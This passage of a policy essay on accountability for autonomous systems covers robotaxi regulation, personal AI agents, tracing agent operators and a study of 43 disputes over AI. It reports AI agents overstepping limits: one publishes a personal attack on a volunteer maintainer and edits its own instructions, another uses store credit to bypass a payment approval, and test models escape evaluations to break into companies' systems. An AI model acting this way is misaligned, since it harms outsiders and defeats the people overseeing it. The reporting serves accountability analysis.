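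The case for local consent is that a city has to deal with problems that a statewide crash rate leaves out. Its ambulances get stuck behind the cars, and its residents know where children get off the school bus. In December 2025, the school district in Austin had to ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the beginning and end of the school day, after they had passed stopped school buses. Voters can also remove a city council that makes a bad decision about their street, but they do not elect California's utilities commissioners.

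Each argument is persuasive about a different decision. Whether the software can recognise a pedestrian at night does not depend on the city, so there is little sense in testing it in every town. The city does matter when deciding where the cars may wait, which streets they should avoid and what data the city receives. A state could let cities set those conditions without letting them ban the service. Frey's letter points in this direction, and California's emergency orders are a small step towards it. The conditions would need limits, because a city could otherwise effectively ban the service by forbidding the cars to stop anywhere.

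This division would still not satisfy the drivers. A robotaxi takes just as many fares from them whether or not it blocks ambulances, and an agency that tests brakes and sensors has no reason to count lost jobs. Before the vote on Frey's veto, Wonsley said that if the vote failed she would introduce another resolution, this time about rideshare workers' jobs.

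## AI agents: the people affected by someone else's assistant

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots work through their owners' accounts, answering email, browsing websites, booking tables and buying things, often while the owner is doing something else. A fire captain who finds a robotaxi blocking a street can see which company to call, but someone who gets a message from an AI agent may see only the name of the agent's owner, or an invented one.

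In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that within a day a stranger was outside his home late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the stranger's offer, sent the address and replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the stranger arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes for the $10 keyboard, left without it and posted a negative review, according to Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item*. Muse then apologized, again from Robb's account, and proposed another meeting.

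According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Robb later learned that he had allowed this himself by choosing "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message template containing his address. Muse then sent it to everyone who made an offer. The buyer had no settings to check, and all the messages, including the apology, appeared to come from Robb. He received the bad review, though he had written none of the messages.

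Other outsiders lose less. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes an agent that booked a restaurant table for an evening when its owner had other plans. The owner had the agent cancel and ask the restaurant to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed, so it bore the cost of the agent's mistake. An agent can also affect people by reading their messages. In NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping*, Amanda Williamson of Deloitte pointed out that owners who give an agent access to their inboxes also make that choice for every friend, relative and colleague who writes to them.

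### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He reviews changes that strangers propose to the code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his account of a surge in poor contributions from coding agents. The project had responded by requiring contributions to involve a person who could show that they understood the change.

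In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request under that rule. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database records that the post named him and accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". 404 Media quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

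Shambaugh could see the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code. A reader showed him how to turn this public record into a timeline, he writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. This suggested that no human was typing, but it did not show who had started the agent or with what instructions.

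He also had no obvious company to ask, because the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people can install and run themselves. So he appealed to everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

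The operator also published the agent's standing instructions, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The agent could edit these instructions, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had written the post without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Outsiders cannot check these estimates, because the only activity records available to him were those on GitHub.

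Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The agent had earlier posted an apology but left the accusations online. The operator remained anonymous, so Shambaugh could not hold anyone publicly responsible. He defended himself mainly through his own blog, and acknowledged that he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had hours to spare that day.

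The technology magazine Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. This second wrong ended differently, with the magazine retracting the article and the reporter apologising and taking responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as the ordinary system of reputation working, because readers knew whom to blame and how to put pressure on them.

### Agents that got out of their tests

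Even a company with its own security staff may be unable to tell whose agent attacked it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days after the disclosure that its own models had carried out the attack.

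The models had been undergoing a security evaluation. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and brought in outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research. The disclosure led Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the internet and then entered an organisation's systems without permission. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the internet access to a configuration error at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic.

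In October, the European Commission asked both companies about their safety measures, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

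Some lawyers say the EU's AI Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to KultureGeek, Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks arising from development, and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

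The official's reading makes sense for outsiders, who suffer the same intrusion whether or not the model is on sale. But it also means that the duty begins only once the model escapes, although the most important safeguards are those a company sets up before the test.

### Tracing an agent to a responsible person

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and said platforms should have a duty to enforce those rules. In *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, Srinivasan (2026) similarly wants lawmakers to require traceability before harm forces courts to improvise. Neither proposes a complete system, but the incidents above indicate what one would need.

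An **identifier** could work like a car's number plate. Each agent would attach a code to its messages, purchases and posts, and a provider or registry would know who was responsible for that code. Cryptographic signatures would make the codes hard to forge. Shambaugh could have reported the code on the first day, and the registry could have forwarded his complaint or, if a court ordered it, disclosed the operator's name. Meta and OpenAI could add codes to their own agents. If people run an agent themselves, websites such as GitHub would have to demand a code before accepting its contributions, but some operators would pass their agents off as humans.

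A registry would reduce privacy by keeping a central list of who runs which agent. If an agent used the same identifying code everywhere, shops and websites could also combine their records to track its owner across the internet. Using a different code for each website would prevent this, as long as only the registry could link the codes. Requiring a court order to identify an operator would protect those with good reason to stay anonymous, but would make small complaints too expensive to pursue.

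One code may not be enough if several agents share a task. In Srinivasan's example, company X's agent passes work to company Y's, which calls on company Z's, and the combination causes harm. No human chose that combination, and the business that started the task may not know which agents took part, so each agent would have to pass on the earlier codes with the work. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Srinivasan notes that the law does not specify which of the three companies is responsible for the harm.

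**Disclosure** is simpler. A line saying "Muse wrote this for Matt Robb, who has not read it" would have let the keyboard buyer ask for Robb's own confirmation before setting out. Agent providers would have to add the line, and email and messaging services would have to keep it visible. Bellotti and Edwards similarly asked designers in 2001 to disclose who else was acting through a system. But the line also reveals that the owner uses an agent and may not be watching the account, which could interest a burglar or a fraudster. People may also start to ignore the line if it appears on every message.

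**Activity logs** would record the owner's instruction, the permissions in force, the model used and each action with its time. With such a log, Shambaugh could have found out whether the operator ordered the post. The provider, or the operator of a self-run agent, would have to keep the log and give an affected person the relevant part. The log would also need protection against later changes. The copy of MJ Rathbun's instructions that the agent posted, for example, lacked the last lines of the copy that the operator released.

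Logs also help where identifiers fail. An agent that breaks into a computer system is unlikely to present a valid identifier, but Anthropic found three intrusions by searching its records. Logs also pose a serious privacy risk because they contain messages from people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Deleting logs sooner would reduce this risk but also destroy evidence of harm that takes months to surface.

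A **complaint channel** has to lead to a human. The keyboard buyer's messages went to Robb's account, where Muse answered them. A button beside the message could instead send the complaint to the owner and the provider, with a deadline for a reply and a way to pause the agent in the meantime. Marketplaces, code-sharing sites and messaging services would have to build the button, and providers would have to employ people to respond. The service should hide complaints from the agent, which might otherwise use the sender's identity or what happened to them in another post. It would also need to check complaints before pausing an agent for long, since a competitor could file false ones to disrupt a business.

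**Reversal** is possible for some actions but not others. A provider could hold an order or a post for ten minutes so that the owner can cancel it, and a shop could offer a longer period for returns. Websites could remove a false accusation and show a correction in the same place. But revealing a home address to a stranger can't be undone, so actions of that kind need approval beforehand. The approval requirement also has to cover every way of getting the same result. Mint describes an agent that needed its owner's approval for card payments but used her store credit to buy a bikini without asking.

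To reverse an action, a company must keep details of the transaction and what came before it, including data about the other party. It must also decide who pays for the reversal. If an owner gets a refund for an order that an agent placed by mistake, the shop may lose the sale and the delivery cost. A fair rule would make the owner or the provider cover the outsider's costs, instead of relying on goodwill as in the restaurant case.

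None of this makes anyone pay compensation unless the law requires it. On 1 October 2026 two American senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make developers and businesses liable, even criminally, when their agents hack other people's systems. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) contrasts the bill with a large provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The bill would be relevant to Hugging Face but would probably do little for Shambaugh, because the agent attacked him on its own website without hacking into anything.

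### What users want to know about an agent's instructions

The file that MJ Rathbun's operator published resembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a language model. These instructions take precedence over what the user types. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from companies and public repositories. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style, values and safety rules, and then surveyed 109 people who use AI.

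Of these participants, 89 per cent wanted some transparency about system prompts and 79 per cent wanted some influence over them. For transparency, 27 per cent wanted the full text and 23 per cent wanted a summary. Only 8 per cent wanted unrestricted editing, and more preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options. Most (73 per cent) also considered the security risks of publication a valid concern. The participants were frequent users, 44 per cent of them daily, so the results may not reflect what occasional users want.

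They reflect the interests of non-users even less. The most popular times for disclosure were first use, system updates and visits to the settings page, none of which the keyboard buyer would encounter. Publishing the full text of a prompt would let outsiders read it too, and a journalist or researcher could look for instructions that put other people at risk. A public history of changes would also be useful, because companies can rewrite prompts quickly. Neumann and colleagues document that xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week in July 2025.

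But a provider's system prompt is only part of what directs a personal agent. Robb's choice of "allow always" caused the late-night visit, and that choice would not appear in any text that Meta published for all users. An owner's instructions may also include details about their health, money or family, so publishing them would be a poor general solution. The log extract described above would give the affected person what they need and leave out the rest.

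### Five grounds for a moral complaint

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) offers a framework that third parties can use to challenge a machine's moral judgment. It is meant for "artificial moral agents", AI systems presented as making moral or at least ethically informed decisions. A coding agent isn't presented that way, but the framework's five grounds for a challenge fit MJ Rathbun's post well.

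| Ground | What a person can object to | In Shambaugh's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The action is wrong by its consequences, by a rule or duty, or by the standard of good character | The post attacked a volunteer for applying his project's rule |
| Epistemological | The system relied on false, missing or irrelevant information, or on biased data | The post contained invented facts |
| Explainable | The system gives no adequate account of why it acted | Even the operator did not know why the agent had published the post |
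| Empirical | The result was unintended, or the system departed from its function | The operator had set the agent up to fix bugs |
| Evaluative | People cannot give feedback, intervene or override | Shambaugh could not stop the post or have it removed |

The person making the complaint also states the phase of the system's development and how far the harm reaches, from one individual to the whole world. Aijaz writes this as *P* ∩ *E* ∩ *S* ⇒ *C*, where *P* is the phase, *E* the grounds, *S* the spheres of influence and *C* the resulting challenge. The symbol ∩ normally means the members that sets share, but a phase, a ground and a sphere have no members in common, so the formula is easier to use as a checklist with three headings. Any numbers the complainant adds reflect their own judgment, so they can help rank several complaints but cannot prove one.

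The checklist would help someone like Shambaugh distinguish between a factual error, an unfair attack and the lack of a way to intervene, but it would not help him find out where to complain. Aijaz acknowledges that the framework assumes clear legal routes, that challenges usually come after release, and that a system may make millions of decisions about individuals before anyone contests it. Aijaz adds that harm to one person becomes easier to contest once it affects a community, but this is little help to someone whom an agent has singled out by name.

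### Amazon against Perplexity

AI agents also affect website owners, some of whom want to keep them out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon claimed the assistant created security risks and Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

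Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own AI. It compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address and card details at checkout. It also said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its ads. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily banned Perplexity's shopping assistant from customers' accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's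 computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court left its decision in place. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The appeals court ruled on a temporary ban under two hacking laws and did not decide whether agents must identify themselves or who pays when one harms somebody.

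The ruling may not protect all personal agents either. The Los Angeles Times notes that Comet runs on the customer's own computer, whereas Muse and Dots run on cloud computers. If a provider's computer contacts a shop directly, the shop could argue that the provider, rather than the customer, is gaining access. Two agents that do the same shopping might then have different legal positions because of where they run.

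Whether a website should be able to refuse agents depends partly on its reasons and its power. Matplotlib's volunteers have limited time, and a contributor they turn away can still copy the free code and change it. Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp is harder to defend. According to Help Net Security's *EU targets Meta over WhatsApp AI access restrictions* (2026), Meta AI has been the only assistant available there since 15 January 2026, and the European Commission took the preliminary view that this broke competition rules.

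Requiring agents to identify themselves would let matplotlib apply its rule and would have given Shambaugh somewhere to start. It would also help Amazon or Meta identify and block competitors' agents, so lawmakers who introduce such a requirement should also limit the grounds on which a dominant platform may refuse an identified agent.

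## Which challenges succeed: evidence from 43 disputes

Tracing an AI agent to its operator gives an affected person someone to complain to, but it doesn't make the operator respond. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and five colleagues compared 43 disputes to learn what makes operators respond. The disputes ranged from a refund on two airline tickets to a benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government.

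### How the researchers chose the disputes

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", then added cases from the press and from two earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept a dispute only if identifiable people had taken concrete action against an identifiable organisation and made a specific demand. That rule excluded manifestos, academic criticism and general complaints online. They stopped at 43 disputes, when further cases added nothing new.

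One researcher drew up a timeline of each dispute and recorded who challenged whom, over what, how, and with what result. Two others each coded half of the cases. Their results differed from the first researcher's in 12 cases, mostly because the second reader had found documents that the first had missed, and the researchers settled these differences by discussion. The basic facts are therefore probably sound, but the explanations of why each dispute ended as it did depend more on judgement.

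The study takes its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his account, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A minister answers to parliament in this way, for example. People who contest an AI system claim the role of the forum. They can question and judge the operator, but they usually need a court, a regulator or bad publicity to impose consequences.

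Resistance involves no such relationship. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, mention Amazon drivers who put stickers over the AI cameras that watched them. The drivers stopped the recording without asking Amazon to answer for it. By contrast, the French data protection authority contested Amazon's monitoring of warehouse workers by investigating the company and fining it €32 million. Because Pi and colleagues left out resistance, their study cannot show whether contesting a system works better than resisting it.

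### Who challenges what

The disputes involved four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually complain or sue after they have suffered a loss. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a whole population when nobody can trace the harm to particular victims. Unions, professional associations and employees often act before any harm occurs. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees petitioned against a Pentagon contract, and the company decided not to renew it. Regulators normally have power over companies, but they become challengers when gaps in the law or national borders prevent them from enforcing their decisions.

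Individuals acted without the support of a group, union or regulator in only two of the cases in the study's table. One was a customer's lawsuit over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs, which ended without a result. The other was a passenger's claim against Air Canada.

Challengers object to a system's outputs, its design, its use for a particular purpose, the conduct of the organisation behind it, or the infrastructure it needs. A chatbot's wrong answer is an output. The Dutch tax authority's decision to treat dual nationality as a sign of benefit fraud was part of a system's design. Opponents of face recognition in São Paulo's metro objected to its use there, and residents of Peculiar, Missouri, objected to a data centre. Many disputes begin with an output and move on to its causes. In Arkansas, people whose hours of home care had been cut went on to challenge the formula behind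 the cuts and the state's failure to explain it.

### How organisations respond

Organisations mostly push back, in six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation |
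| Restrict who can bring a challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a face-recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it. The court disagreed |
| Justify the system | After a false face-recognition match led to the arrest of a pregnant woman, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" |
| Avoid scrutiny | Non-disclosure agreements prevented elected officials in Peculiar from telling residents about the data centre |
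| Concede a little and delay | Amazon appealed against the French fine and continued the monitoring in the meantime |

Some of these replies may be justified, since police officers make mistakes that are not the software's fault. But even a reply that fails can help the organisation, because the challengers must spend time and money disproving it. For example, Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, so regulators had to discover it themselves.

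The Air Canada dispute began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt booked two flights, but the airline refused the reduction. Its policy, on another page of its website, ruled out applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline denied liability for information from its representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why.

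The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Pi and colleagues attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it comes from the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt won without a lawyer and without knowing how the chatbot worked, as we would expect from Walmsley's argument about contestability. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and the website plainly belonged to Air Canada.

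### What shapes the result

Five factors recur in the disputes. A challenge does better if the harm is tangible and people can trace it to someone. Coalitions and publicity put pressure on the organisation to act. The organisation weighs that pressure against the burden of changing, which is smaller if it has an alternative ready. Somebody must also have the power to enforce a result.

The fifth factor is how challengers frame the dispute. Teachers in Houston could not inspect the commercial software that rated their work, so they argued that the school district had denied them due process. In 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not challenge.

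Strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another. The writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books and the European critics of Clearview both had organised support and well-documented complaints. Anthropic was subject to American copyright law, and in 2025 it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets that contained pirated books. European authorities fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has no offices or assets in the EU and has largely avoided paying.

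Pi and colleagues sort the results into four levels. Individuals may receive money or a corrected decision, the organisation may repair or abandon the system, laws or policies may change, or little may happen. Wider changes can come before individual remedies. In 2025, while families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers were still undecided, the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

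### Exam grades in Britain and care budgets in Idaho

In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm helped set the A-level grades that British universities use for admission. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed, and state schools suffered most. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, lawyers threatened to sue, and within days the government reinstated the teachers' grades.

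The students could see the harm in their own results. The government and its exam regulator were clearly responsible, and the teachers' grades were already available. The dispute also shows that harm to many people is not necessarily diffuse, since the algorithm affected a whole year group but each student received an individual grade.

The dispute in Idaho concerns adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for the help they need to live in their communities, and a formula set each person's yearly budget. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state drastically cut their support and refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. It says the notice and hearing system made it almost impossible to appeal a budget,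 even for people who could show problems with the formula.

The lawsuit began in January 2012. A federal court stopped the cuts and made the state publish the formula, then struck the formula down in March 2016. In a settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system. It missed deadlines in 2020 and 2022, as ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) recounts. The state had planned to base the new budgets on an assessment whose manual Medicaid recipients were not allowed to read. In 2023 the court ruled that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, and in 2024 it agreed to appoint a special master, an independent expert who helps carry out a settlement.

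Pi and colleagues treat the long wait as an example of strategic delay. The state's account, in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), instead blames the postponement on new concerns that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised shortly before a launch planned for June 2022. The court later ordered a completely different model, which sent the health department "back to square one". Both sides therefore contributed to the delay, but the plaintiffs had good reason to object, since the planned replacement would have repeated the secrecy they had sued over.

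The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011 until a new model is ready, and that Medicaid pays for trained people to help with appeals. But the settlement took more than $40,000 in expert fees and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, according to Johnson and colleagues. The delay has also hurt care providers, whose pay rates the legislature cut by $21.8 million in 2026. News From The States reported that this partly reversed increases from 2022, which some lawmakers said were meant to support the new budget tool.

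Like the British students, the Idaho plaintiffs could show what the harm was and who had caused it, and they had a court order as well. But Britain could return to grades that already existed, while Idaho had no such alternative and had to devise a new way of setting budgets. A court can stop a cut much more easily than it can design a replacement. The disputes also differ in other ways, including the amount of national press attention and the approach of the university year, so the comparison cannot prove that having an alternative was decisive.

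### Harm without a single author

In both disputes, people knew who was responsible. Pi and colleagues found that harm appears harder to contest if it is diffuse, builds up gradually or involves several organisations. They cite Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. Applicants accuse the company of discriminating by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and the employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024 a court allowed the applicants to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. The case was still unresolved when the study appeared.

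Systems that change a shared environment tend to cause harm of this kind, partly because they split a loss into many small ones. If the charging controller on the street with forty drivers costs each of them the equivalent of 50 cents a night in lost time, together they lose €7,300 a year. Each driver loses only about €183 of that, spread over 365 nights, and no single night's loss is large enough to dispute. Moffatt, by contrast, lost several hundred dollars at once and had a screenshot as evidence.

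Such harm also has several causes. A car may charge slowly because of the operator's rule, the thin cable and the neighbours who plugged in at six, so each party can truthfully say that the others contributed. Feedback loops can hide a system's part in the harm, and people who don't use the system may not know it exists.

Challengers can sometimes estimate a system's overall effects before it is used. Because Missouri published a proposed formula for home care in advance, legal aid groups and researchers could work with nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate its effects, Johnson and colleagues report. Reviews found errors, and the state delayed the change. When it later switched to the new formula, fewer people lost care than the early projections had suggested. Monitoring appeals, as in Alfrink and colleagues' five-loop model, could reveal patterns of harm after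 a system is in use, but only for harms that people can appeal against.

### What the 43 disputes cannot show

The study contains little evidence on diffuse harm because it included only disputes with identifiable challengers and an identifiable target. If residents never discover whose software sends traffic down their street, their case cannot qualify. The finding is plausible, but the study probably understates how often such harm goes unchallenged.

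The 43 disputes do not provide a success rate either, because the researchers chose them for variety and used only public sources, which miss complaints that an organisation quietly accepts or ignores. The figures on speed can also mislead, because three of the 13 disputes listed as resolved in the year they began had no substantive result. One of these three was a 30-day hunger strike against Anthropic.

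The study cannot establish causes either. The researchers derived the five factors from the same disputes the factors are meant to explain, and they knew how most of those disputes had ended. They may, for example, have judged an alternative feasible because an organisation had adopted it. A stronger test would rate new disputes on the five factors at the start and check whether the ratings predict the results.

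### Other studies of abandoned systems

The success rate researchers find depends heavily on how they choose their cases. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to abolish an algorithm and found that 24 (60 per cent) had succeeded in at least one place. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems (about 4 per cent). Neither figure is a new campaign's chance of success.

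Johnson and colleagues did find some of the same patterns as Pi and colleagues. Publicity often sped up decisions, as when Oregon dropped a child-welfare screening tool within weeks of an Associated Press article. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than software that other procedures depended on, which fits the contrast between Britain and Idaho. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, while cases that relied on courts or regulators took years. Owners also abandoned consumer products faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. However, the two studies are not independent, because Pi and colleagues drew candidate cases from the earlier one, and 14 of their 43 case descriptions cite it.

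*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) complicates the finding about traceable harm. Across the 962 incidents it examined, having an identifiable culprit did not reliably bring more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a recorded response. Most of them involved deepfakes. The responses came mainly from victims, parents, schools and lawmakers, because nobody could find the people responsible. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023, families campaigned for new laws, which the state and federal governments passed in 2025.

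A recorded response is not necessarily a remedy, and Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the responses in the database did not meet the database's own definition of an official reply. But the incidents suggest that vivid harm can lead to a new law even when no one knows who is responsible. A slow charge or a busier street usually has no vivid victim, and it is usually unclear who is responsible.

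Organisations also abandon systems for reasons that public disputes don't reveal. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh found in the database. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have. Technical and other development problems played a part in 14 of these, a lack of money, time or expertise in nine, and ethical concerns in only three. The survey was small and most of the projects had never reached the public, but it suggests that challengers may get further by also showing an organisation what a system costs to maintain and defend.

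*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that governments had cancelled. The preliminary findings, published in The MJ, a British local government magazine, covered more than 50 systems that had been paused or cancelled, often for overlapping reasons. Some officials had found a system less useful than they expected.

Abandoned systems often return. PredPol lost contracts with several cities and renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023, SoundThinking acquired some of its technology. Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent successes from their count because the operator had reintroduced the system or continued to use it elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed operations in Pittsburgh.
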